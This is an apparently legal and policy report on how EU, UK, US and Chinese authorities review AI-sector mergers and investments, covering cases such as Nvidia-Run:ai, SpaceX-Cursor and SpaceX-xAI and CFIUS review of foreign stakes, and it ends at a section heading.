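Turnover, a company's sales in its last financial year, is a reasonable guide to the importance of a supermarket chain or a cement maker, but less so for an AI company. An AI company may spend years developing a model or a tool before it sells much, and a buyer pays for what the company might become. Hugging Face, for which Nvidia agreed to pay nearly $13 billion, has annual revenue of only about $150 million, Bologa reports. That revenue would fall short of the main EU test even if all of it came from European customers.

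To catch purchases of companies with little revenue, Germany and Austria have added thresholds based on the value of the deal (€400 million in Germany), though the target must also have substantial operations in the country. Britain's test for large companies, in force since January 2025, requires neither revenue at the target nor any overlap between the two businesses, so Microsoft or Google could meet it when buying a start-up with barely any British sales. The CMA also has considerable freedom in choosing which product or service to measure. In the Inflection case, it counted visits to chatbot websites. British law is therefore less likely than EU law to miss an important AI deal, but it gives companies less certainty because they can't tell from their accounts alone whether a deal meets the test.

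### What the Illumina judgment ruled out

The European Commission has tried to review smaller deals through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. The article allows a national authority to refer a merger to the Commission if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in that authority's country.

The Commission used Article 22 against the American company Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA. In September 2020 Illumina announced that it would buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor any national ones. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal anyway. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it.

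On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's decisions to accept these requests. It held that an authority that can't review a deal under its own national law can't refer that deal to the Commission. The court's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), explains that thresholds are "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" and that companies must be able to work out easily whether they need permission and from whom. Illumina had already spun off Grail that June, so the ruling came too late to save the merger.

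The judgment also led seven national authorities to withdraw their referrals of Microsoft's Inflection deal, as Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* recounts. But the court had not considered cases where national law lets an authority choose to review deals below its usual thresholds. Eight EU countries had such call-in powers in early 2025: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. The Commission encouraged others to adopt them.

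### How Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai reached Brussels

Run:ai is an Israeli company whose software divides work among the chips in a data centre so that customers get more out of them. Nvidia, which dominates the market for those chips, agreed to buy it in 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition*, officials could worry either that Nvidia might use the software to make its chips even more attractive, or that it might suppress a product that helped customers buy fewer of them.

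Run:ai's revenues were "negligible", in the words of a Commission statement that EU Reporter republished, and the deal met neither EU nor Italian thresholds. Italy's competition authority nevertheless has a call-in power, dating from 2022, which it can use if three conditions hold:

1. No more than six months have passed since the deal closed.
2. The companies meet one of Italy's two national turnover thresholds, or have worldwide turnover above €5 billion.
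3. The authority sees concrete risks to competition in Italy, taking into account harm to small innovative companies.

Nvidia was large enough to meet the second condition. Under guidance the authority issued in February 2024, a target with no Italian turnover can still meet the third, for instance if it is an important innovator. Once the authority calls in a deal, the companies must notify it within 30 days or face fines.

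Italy called in the deal and then asked the Commission to take over the review. The Commission agreed on 31 October 2024, less than two months after the Illumina judgment, and Nvidia could not close the deal until the review ended. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia Run:AI Referral* dates Nvidia's formal notification to 15 November. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December. According to DatacenterDynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*, it found that Nvidia would have "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to make its chips work badly with competing software, and that customers had enough alternatives to Run:ai.

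Nvidia sued anyway. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice of the case, *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), the company argues that Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" can't support a referral because they create as much uncertainty for companies as the practice that the Illumina judgment stopped. It also argues that Italy made its request too late.

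The ruling in Illumina favours the Commission. The court objected to referrals by authorities with no power over a deal under their own law, and Italy had that power. Nvidia can instead rely on the court's reasoning. A company can't easily predict whether the Italian authority will see a "concrete risk" in the purchase of an Israeli start-up with no Italian sales, and it would have to make a similar prediction for each of the eight regimes like Italy's. Wolters Kluwer cites the competition lawyer Alan Riley's warning that companies may start notifying several authorities just to be safe, at considerable expense to both.

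When the EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question may mean that they consider Italy's use of its own law a matter for Italy, which would help the Commission, but judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings.

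The court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, the Commission will lose its main way to review AI deals below the EU thresholds unless legislators change the regulation. National authorities could still review the deals themselves. If Nvidia wins only because Italy missed a deadline, the question raised by its first argument will remain unresolved.

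China's market regulator can also require companies to notify it of deals below its thresholds. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into the American chipmaker Qualcomm for completing its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip company, without filing the notification the regulator had demanded.

### From option to closing: SpaceX and Cursor

The public may learn little about the review of even a very large deal, as SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor shows. Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes an AI coding assistant.

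| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Cursor grants SpaceX an exclusive option to buy it, and the two sign a separate compute agreement |
| 12 June | SpaceX lists on the stock market |
| 16 June | SpaceX announces that it has exercised the option, and the companies sign a merger agreement |
| 14 August | The merger takes effect |

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the April terms let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to "work together". Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* cites the merger filing for the dates of the option and the compute agreement, but the filing does not disclose the compute agreement's terms. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a statement by Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, confirms that SpaceX had the option and exercised it.

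The option needed no HSR filing, but the purchase almost certainly did, because its price was about 450 times the threshold. *SpaceX exercises option to buy Cursor for USD60b* (Durán) reports that SpaceX would have owed Cursor $4 billion if the deal had failed on antitrust grounds. The fee, nearly 7% of the price, shows that the companies considered this risk and that Cursor wanted protection against it, but not that either side thought it likely.

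Most of what happened next is not public. SatNews wrote in August that federal reviews were nearly complete, but named no source. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* says the deal had regulatory approval by the time it closed, but doesn't name the agency or the date. This may be an inference from the closing itself. Neither account mentions a second request, an early termination or any conditions.

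The waiting period most likely expired or ended early with no in-depth investigation. The deal closed 59 days after signing, enough time for one 30-day waiting period, or nearly two if SpaceX withdrew and refiled. A full second request would normally have taken much longer. The companies could also have filed before June, because the agencies accept filings based on a letter of intent. An analyst can check the FTC's early-termination notices under both Musk's name and SpaceX's, since the FTC listed Musk personally as the buyer of Mesh.

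Officials had reason to examine the merger carefully because Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly $15 billion a year for compute, competes with Cursor in coding tools, and has supplied models that Cursor's product runs on. The agencies have published nothing about how the merger would affect these relationships.

The compute agreement also raises the question of whether SpaceX took control of Cursor during the waiting period, which the HSR Act forbids and lawyers call gun-jumping. The two companies were already collaborating, and The Next Web treats Grok 4.5, a model released in July, as a joint product, but independent companies may lawfully work together under a supply contract. Cursor also announced an acquisition the day before the merger closed, which suggests that it was still running its business, although merger agreements often give the buyer a veto over such purchases. Without the compute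 agreement's terms, outsiders can't judge how independent Cursor remained.

It is also unclear whether the deal needed approval from the European Commission. Durán puts Cursor's annualised revenue in late April at $3 billion, but the EU tests use turnover from the last full financial year. Cursor was growing so quickly that its 2025 sales were probably far lower, and only part of them came from Europe.

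### Mistakes to avoid at this stage

The HSR Act allows the agencies to sue over a merger at any time, even if they have already examined it, so the end of a waiting period is not a ruling that the deal is lawful. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020, though it lost at trial in November 2025. Clearance also does not protect the merged company's later conduct. The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai partly because it thought Nvidia had no incentive to make its chips work badly with rival software. If Nvidia did so now, the Commission could still pursue it for abusing a dominant position.

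A change in an investor's stake can require a filing even if the original purchase was already reviewed or was exempt. After SpaceX bought xAI, Tesla converted its investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX. The conversion needed its own American clearance, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in March. If Amazon or Google exchanged its non-voting shares in Anthropic for voting ones, it would probably have to file too. When reviewers first see the contracts, they should record the date and terms of every right to convert. They should also add new purchases to what the investor already holds, because HSR thresholds apply to the total.

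A deal below the HSR Act's filing threshold can still be unlawful, because the Clayton Act's ban on anticompetitive acquisitions has no minimum size. In 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its main rival, PowerReviews, in a deal that required no filing. The Justice Department sued the following year and won. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 Towercast judgment, authorities in the EU can challenge a completed merger below the thresholds if a dominant company abused its position by making it. If a deal's price or structure leaves it just short of a filing requirement, that is a reason to read the negotiating documents.

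## How the United States reviews foreign investors in AI and cloud companies

CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, has no minimum deal size. Its authority depends on who the investor is, what the company does and which rights come with the shares, so it can review a stake worth a few million dollars but may have no power over one worth $25 billion. For a small stake in a frontier developer, the rights usually determine whether CFIUS can review the deal.

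### The committee and its timetable

President Gerald Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975. Its powers now come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress last overhauled in 2018 through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). The Treasury chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department take part without a vote.

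Most filings are voluntary. The parties can submit a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice has a longer timetable:

1. CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal.
2. If it needs more time, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to this stage unless officials find that they will not harm national security.
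3. If conditions can't resolve the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to suspend or prohibit it.

Companies file voluntarily because clearance from CFIUS is much more final than the end of an HSR waiting period. A cleared deal has a "safe harbor", so CFIUS can reopen it only for reasons such as a material misstatement or a serious breach of conditions. If a deal hasn't been cleared, CFIUS can open a review on its own initiative years after closing. The courts can't review the President's judgment of the risk, but they can require a fair procedure. In 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects in Oregon, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

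### Deals within the committee's reach

CFIUS can review any deal, in any industry, that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it, so a minority shareholder with vetoes over such matters may have it. Assets can also count as a business, so a foreign buyer that copied Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection by taking a licence and hiring nearly all the staff might face a review. A licence alone generally wouldn't lead to one.

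FIRRMA added some stakes that fall short of control, but only in what the regulations call a TID US business. The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. The company must deal in critical technologies, operate or supply certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of these, according to the regulation as FindLaw reproduces it:

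- access to material technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, a board observer or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in substantive decisions about the sensitive part of the business, other than by voting its shares

A frontier developer most likely qualifies through the personal data it collects. The regulations cover several kinds of identifiable information, including health and financial details, if the company has collected them on more than a million people. A developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has almost certainly passed that threshold, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and debts.

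The infrastructure test relies on an official list that includes data centres at the landing points of undersea cables, but not data centres in general. A foreign fund could therefore take a board seat at a company that owns only AI data centres, and CFIUS might have no authority over the stake unless the company met one of the other two tests. CFIUS could still review a purchase of the whole company.

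The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has more difficulty reviewing the construction of a new data centre than a takeover, because the investor isn't buying an existing business. The Stargate venture, for example, was mainly a plan to build new data centres. CFIUS can examine some purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. A joint venture generally falls within its main powers only if a partner contributes an American business that the foreign partner could control.

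### Are model weights a critical technology?

CFIUS relies mainly on the export control lists to identify critical technology and has no technology list of its own. Whether a developer deals in critical technology therefore depends heavily on whether the Commerce Department controls the export of its models.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Commerce imposed the control on grounds of regional stability, one of the grounds that make a listed item a critical technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce finished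 rescinding it.

On 19 November 2026, Commerce removed the export classification for model weights through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal. Advanced weights therefore have no export classification of their own, and training a frontier model does not by itself mean that a developer deals in critical technology.

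A foreign investor that took a board seat at a leading AI developer between January 2025 and November 2026 arguably invested in a critical technology company, because model weights were still on the export control list even though nobody was enforcing the control. Anyone examining such a deal should check the list as it stood when the parties signed.

A developer's status with CFIUS could also change quickly, even between the signing of a deal and its closing. In June 2026 Commerce required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, then later withdrew the requirement, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies. CFIUS treats anything controlled under that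 power as critical technology. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used the power before. Lawyers doubt that it covers remote access, because Commerce had long held that using software on someone else's server was not an export. But the episode showed that Commerce can do by letter to one company what normally takes a published rule.

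A developer may also have other controlled technology. For example, OpenAI designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, and exporting advanced chip technology to many countries requires a licence.

### A Gulf fund buys 3% of a developer

Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf state buys 3% of a frontier developer without gaining control of it. At OpenAI's last reported valuation, the stake would cost more than $25 billion. The fund is a foreign person, and it can't use the exemption for certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

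| What the fund gets with its shares | Can CFIUS review the stake? | Must the fund file first? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reports only | No | No |
| Technical information, but no role on the board | Only if the information concerns a critical technology or listed infrastructure | Only if the developer has critical technology that needs a licence for the fund's country |
| A board observer | Yes, if the developer is a TID US business | Same as above |

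If the fund gets only its shares and the developer's accounts, CFIUS has no jurisdiction, however sensitive the developer's work or high the price. The result is the same in one of the regulations' examples, published on the eCFR, in which a foreign investor puts money into a company through a fund and sits on the fund's advisory board, but gets no information from the company and has no say in its decisions. The example ends with the words "Assuming no other facts", but in practice there are often other facts, such as a side letter or a plan to build data centres together, and officials would need to read those agreements too.

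If the fund later obtains the right to send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS can then review the investment because the developer holds personal data on millions of people. An observer can't vote but hears the discussion and usually gets the papers. The fund needn't have bought any more shares, since FIRRMA covers a change in an existing investor's rights, according to the rulemaking notice on govinfo.

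The regulations count technical information only if someone would need it to make a critical technology, or if it reveals how listed infrastructure works. If model weights aren't a critical technology, a description of how the developer trained them may not count either. A fund with no observer could then receive detailed briefings on training methods, and CFIUS might have no power to object. Oddly, removing the export classification seems to leave such briefings less regulated than an observer's seat, which is more visible.

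The fund has to file in two situations. The first is when it buys at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the fund. A 3% stake is far below the 25% threshold. The second is when it makes a reviewable investment in a company whose critical technology would need a licence for export to the fund's home country. A developer that designs its own advanced chips could well meet this test, because the November rule restored licence requirements for exporting such technology to a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The fund would have to file at least 30 days before closing, and the penalty for not filing can be as high as the value of the deal.

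### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Once CFIUS has jurisdiction, it must analyse the risk in three parts. The threat is the investor's intention and ability to do harm. The vulnerability is whatever exposes the American business to that harm. The consequence is the damage to national security if the investor exploited the vulnerability. Officials need evidence on all three because the risk is low if the investor is trustworthy, or if the business, such as a bakery, offers little opportunity to harm national security.

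The intelligence agencies would assess the threat from the Gulf fund. They would probably worry less about the fund's government, an American partner, than about who else might get the fund's information. A fund that also backs Chinese technology companies, or shares staff and data centres with them, would seem a greater threat than one that has sold those holdings.

The observer's role determines much of the vulnerability. Board papers may cover release dates, chip supplies and security breaches, but they don't normally contain model weights. If the fund also had engineers working at the developer, the risk of a leak would be much higher. The theft of weights would also have more lasting consequences than the leak of a product plan, which loses its value within months, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

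CFIUS might block the observer or allow one under a mitigation agreement, which could, for instance, require the observer to leave the room when directors discuss security. It would have to base those terms on its analysis of this particular deal, which outsiders rarely see, rather than on a general dislike of Gulf investment.

### Known stakes held by Gulf funds and SoftBank

Gulf state funds have invested in most of the leading American AI developers. MGX, from Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. xAI's investors became SpaceX shareholders when SpaceX bought xAI. The size of most of these holdings and the rights attached to them aren't public.

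In a message to staff that Wired obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted Gulf investment to be purely financial, which would put it in the first row of the table. But he acknowledged that investors who might fund the next round could have some soft power over the company. A developer that expects to need another $20 billion next year has good reason to keep a passive shareholder happy. CFIUS's rules on small stakes are based on access and formal rights, and they don't capture that kind of influence well.

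SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is much larger, at about 12% if the unconfirmed breakdown of OpenAI's shares is right. Japan is a close American ally, which reduces the threat in CFIUS's analysis, but SoftBank isn't exempt from review.

Foreign investors have gone further in data centres, where they are buying whole companies. In October 2025 a group including MGX and the American investment firm BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Two months later SoftBank agreed to pay $4 billion for DigitalBridge, an American firm that invests in data centres. CFIUS can review such a purchase if the foreign party gains control, so in the Aligned deal it would ask how much say MGX has within the group.

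None of this shows whether CFIUS has examined a particular stake. The law requires it to keep filings confidential, including the fact that the parties have filed. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 attributes ten of that year's 140 declarations to investors in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but doesn't name the companies. CFIUS can waive the filing requirement for a state-backed investor if the government doesn't direct its investments and the investor has cooperated in the past. It granted no such waivers in 2025.

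### Broadcom, Qualcomm and technical leadership

In 2018 CFIUS objected to an acquisition because the buyer might run the company badly, whereas most of its cases concern what a foreign owner might take or sabotage.

Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, was trying to buy its American rival Qualcomm for about $117 billion. Qualcomm's board refused, so Broadcom asked shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. Qualcomm took the matter to CFIUS, which on 4 March ordered it to postpone the shareholders' meeting by 30 days.

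A Treasury letter of 5 March set out the reasoning. Qualcomm had remained a leader in 5G, the mobile technology that networks were about to adopt, by spending heavily on research. Broadcom had a reputation for buying companies and cutting costs. If it cut Qualcomm's research, Qualcomm would lose influence over the technical standards for 5G, and the Chinese company Huawei would probably fill the gap. American networks might then depend on Chinese technology. The letter also mentioned Broadcom's relationships with other foreign companies, but the government kept the details secret. On 12 March President Trump prohibited the takeover.

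Broadcom moved its legal home to the United States a few weeks later. It has since bought several large American software companies, including VMware, without needing CFIUS's permission, because it is now an American company itself. CFIUS could act in 2018 only because Broadcom was registered in Singapore. That makes the 2018 argument look strange, because the feared harm was a cut in research spending, which an American owner could impose just as easily.

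In principle, the same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. A 2022 executive order directs CFIUS to consider a deal's effect on American technological leadership in fields including AI. A foreign cloud provider that bought a frontier developer might cut the developer's research budget or divert the developer's compute to its own models. Because training a frontier model costs so much, either change could cause the developer to fall behind within a year.

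The facts are less favourable. Qualcomm's importance came from standards, which last for a decade or more once the industry has built its networks around them, whereas AI models last for months and customers can switch between them. Qualcomm was also the only American company in its position, while the United States has at least five frontier developers. If a foreign owner mismanaged one, the others would probably hire its researchers. The argument would be strongest if a developer had a clear lead in something its rivals could not soon reproduce, or if several developers had already merged.

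Foreign money can also strengthen American leadership. Qualcomm was profitable and didn't need Broadcom's capital when Broadcom tried to take it over, but AI developers need a great deal of capital, and a Gulf fund that pays for new data centres in Texas adds to research capacity. CFIUS would have to show that the buyer's likely management would be worse for the developer than going without the money, a prediction that is difficult to prove or refute.

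### A faster route for trusted investors

The Trump administration has tried to attract investment from allies and keep Chinese investment out. Its America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, asked for a "fast-track" process for investors from certain allied and partner countries (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The memorandum also proposed stronger powers over newly built operations in sensitive fields such as AI. These would help fill the gap in oversight of new data centres, but Congress would have to approve them.

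The fast track became the Known Investor Program. Treasury tested it in 2025 with a group of investors that file often, and in February 2026 it asked for public comments on a wider version. Officials would collect detailed information about an investor in advance so that they don't have to start again with each deal. The proposed criteria don't limit the program to particular countries. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), they depend on the investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. A Gulf fund could therefore qualify if it limited its ties to China.

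The Known Investor Program would bring investors modest benefits. Membership wouldn't guarantee approval or remove any duty to file, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out, and the questionnaire in the trial was longer than the usual one. Membership would mostly save time on the threat part of the analysis. Officials would still have to study the American company, which is likely to be the harder task when that company is a frontier developer.

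The latest annual figures show why investors want a quicker process:

| CFIUS in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Declarations cleared without a full notice | 92 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Notices withdrawn because the parties abandoned the deal | 10 |
| Notices cleared with conditions | 15 |
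| Presidential decisions | 2 |

CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, slightly more than the 325 in 2024, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends*. The total overstates the number of deals because a refiled notice counts twice. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that a quarter of notices were withdrawn and refiled, up from 18% in 2023. Companies usually do this when they are still negotiating near the end of the 90 days, so the statutory deadlines are a poor guide to how long a difficult case takes. The government shutdown that autumn paused the deadlines for another six weeks.

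Deals rarely fail review outright. CFIUS cleared 67% of them in the first stage, not counting the days of the government shutdown. Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 166 deals involving critical technology companies, only eight of which had a Chinese investor. But declarations by Chinese investors across all industries rose from two in 2024 to five in 2025.

### American money going abroad

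Since 2 January 2025 a separate Treasury programme has restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. President Biden ordered it in 2023 on the theory that American investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money, which could help China's armed forces.

Under the programme, investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, allowed but reportable to Treasury, or unaffected, whereas under CFIUS a committee examines individual deals. The current rules cover chips, quantum technology and AI. For AI models, the category can depend on the computing used in training. An investment is prohibited if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and reportable if it was trained with more than 10²³. Lower limits and other tests apply to some uses, such as military ones.

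DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how the limits work. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On that measure alone, an American cloud provider could have bought a stake in DeepSeek, the developer of one of China's best models, and would only have had to notify Treasury.

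Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, reports that a rule Treasury proposed in October 2026 would prohibit some AI deals that investors can now make if they report them. Congress had put the outbound investment programme into law in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The proposal would also add Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and add supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology to the sectors. It replaces the term "AI systems" with "super intelligence systems", following an executive order on terminology. Treasury could fine offenders and force them to sell their investments.

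Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and the existing rules apply until Treasury issues a final version. Treasury has received only about 100 reports under those rules in 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The low number could mean the prohibition deters investors, few Americans wanted to invest in Chinese AI anyway, or some investors haven't reported their deals. Treasury says it has been watching for unreported deals but does not estimate how many there are.

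The outbound programme doesn't cover renting compute to a Chinese developer, because that isn't an investment, but the Commerce rule of 19 November does. It requires a licence for advanced chips in a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A cloud provider that wanted the kind of partnership with a Chinese developer that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic would need to satisfy the outbound rules for the shares and the Commerce rule for the compute.

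## What the United States can do about a merger of two American companies

When both parties to a merger are American, no US agency has a general power to stop it on national security grounds alone. CFIUS can act only when a foreign party is involved, and section 7 of the Clayton Act deals only with competition. The government has several narrower powers over companies that hold defence contracts, security clearances or communications licences, but hardly any of them applied when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

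### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares. The terms valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at about $1 trillion, or $1.25 trillion together. Fox Business' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal valued at over $1T* called the deal the largest merger on record. The combined company now owns SpaceX's rockets and more than 9,000 Starlink communications satellites, as well as xAI's Grok models, its data centres and the social network X. Shortly before the merger, SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as orbiting data centres.

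The American military relies heavily on SpaceX for launches and satellite communications, and the Pentagon buys AI from xAI. A security reviewer would have wanted to know whether xAI's losses, which Tech Brew put at about $1 billion a month, could leave the launch business short of money. The reviewer might also have worried about the Pentagon depending on one company, controlled by one person, for launches, communications and AI. No law required anyone to answer these questions before the deal closed.

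SpaceX and xAI probably didn't have to notify the antitrust agencies either. Patel's *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* points out that the HSR rules exempt a deal when the same person already controls both sides. Control generally means holding at least half of the votes or a contractual right to appoint half of the board. Elon Musk had 79% of the votes in SpaceX and owned most of xAI, according to Mogin Law's *"Jane! Stop this Crazy Thing!" Artificial Intelligence Antitrust Questions Get Extraterrestrial*. Neither company has said whether it filed.

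Later evidence supports Patel's suggestion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as "entities under common control", an accounting term with a similar meaning. It also dates the merger to 2 February, the day Musk announced it. That left no time for a 30-day waiting period unless the companies had secretly filed weeks earlier.

The documented antitrust clearances connected with the deal are for individual shareholders. FTC filings of 11 March cover Tesla's conversion of its xAI investment into SpaceX shares, and Bloomberg Law noted that they list Musk as the seller. HSR notices name whoever ultimately controls a company, so the FTC probably regards Musk as SpaceX's parent, which also fits the exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department could still challenge the merger under the Clayton Act, but they would have to explain how it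 reduced competition between two companies that Musk already controlled.

### Whether CFIUS could have acted

Some accounts of the merger between SpaceX and xAI said CFIUS could review it. Ithildin's *SpaceX-xAI Merger*, published on an anonymous website, bases this claim on SpaceX's classified work. Patel bases a similar argument on the committee's power to open reviews on its own initiative, but acknowledges that there was no foreign buyer.

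The statute doesn't support the claim. Section 721 lets CFIUS review only a "covered transaction", a deal that involves a foreign person or is designed to evade the law. CFIUS can start a review without a filing from the companies, but the deal must still meet that definition. Classified contracts can make a covered transaction more dangerous, but they don't bring a domestic merger within the definition. Musk, who controlled both companies, is an American citizen.

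CFIUS could have a limited role if the merged company has foreign shareholders. If one of the Gulf state funds that had invested in xAI gained a board observer seat at SpaceX or access to its sensitive technical information, CFIUS might be able to review the fund's stake. It could make the fund give up those rights or sell its shares, but SpaceX would keep xAI.

NASA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies cannot prohibit a merger, though Wang wrote in a Reuters report that they "all have some authority" to review mergers. They can reconsider their own contracts and clearances, and the Defense Department can also advise the antitrust agencies.

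### Five partial substitutes

| Power | What officials can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department advice | Tell the FTC or the Justice Department how a merger would affect the military | Block the merger or make either agency sue |
| Foreign ownership rules | Suspend a contractor's clearance, or require it to shut a foreign owner out of classified work | Act against an owner for any reason if there is no foreign influence |
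| Approval of contract transfers | Refuse to accept a new company as the contractor | Object when the original contractor survives under a new owner |
| Communications licences | Refuse to let control of a licence holder change hands | Reach a target that holds no licences |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Exclude a supplier's technology from government systems and contracts | Undo a merger or ban commercial sales |

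### The Defense Department's advice

The Pentagon has assessed mergers for decades. Its current instructions, in *DoD Directive 5000.62* (2017), apply only to deals between American parties, which CFIUS can't review. They cover joint ventures, investments and "strategic alliances" as well as mergers, which would include most partnerships between developers and cloud providers. Officials must consider national security, innovation, competition for defence contracts, and whether a critical supplier might stop supplying a competitor. They must also consider whether the deal could weaken the finances of a company that provides an important military capability, a question that obviously applied to SpaceX and xAI.

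One party must be a "major defense supplier". The term automatically covers the main contractors for major weapons systems, and senior officials can add any company whose technology is potentially significant to defence. They could easily designate a frontier developer.

Higbee, Petkoski and colleagues (2019) trace the merger office's authority to the directive, an internal instruction that gives the department no power over the companies. Officials report their concerns to whichever antitrust agency is handling the case, and recommend action only if that agency asks. The agency must then prove in court that the merger would harm competition.

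The Pentagon's advice is therefore most effective when the security concern is also a competition concern. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, another large weapons maker. The Pentagon supported the suit, and the companies abandoned the merger.

The Pentagon's advice can also help a merger win approval. In 2006 the FTC allowed Boeing and Lockheed to combine their rocket businesses in the United Launch Alliance, even though this left the government with a single supplier for its larger launches, because the Pentagon said the venture would make access to space more reliable. SpaceX later broke that monopoly. Security arguments also featured in the 2025 settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks.

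Congress has tried to get the Pentagon involved sooner. Section 857 of the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires merging companies to send the Pentagon their HSR filing during the waiting period if the deal will need the Pentagon's review. Guidance from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), *Mergers & Acquisitions*, sets broad criteria. A deal may qualify if either company has a defence contract or intends to seek one, or if the deal involves "Applied Artificial Intelligence". The requirement partly makes up for the loss of the longer HSR form's question about defence contracts.

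The department may not be able to use all this information. Greenberg Traurig cites a 2023 finding by Congress's audit office that the Pentagon had too few staff to review more than a small fraction of defence mergers and concentrated on the most expensive. The new guidance will bring in more filings but sets no timetable for reviewing them and no penalty for companies that don't file.

Section 857 also applies only to companies that must make an HSR filing. If Musk's control of both companies exempted SpaceX and xAI from that filing, it also exempted them from notifying the Pentagon. The Pentagon published its guidance on 2 February 2026, the day of the merger. It could still have assessed the deal on its own initiative, but it keeps such assessments confidential.

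### Foreign ownership and the senators' letter

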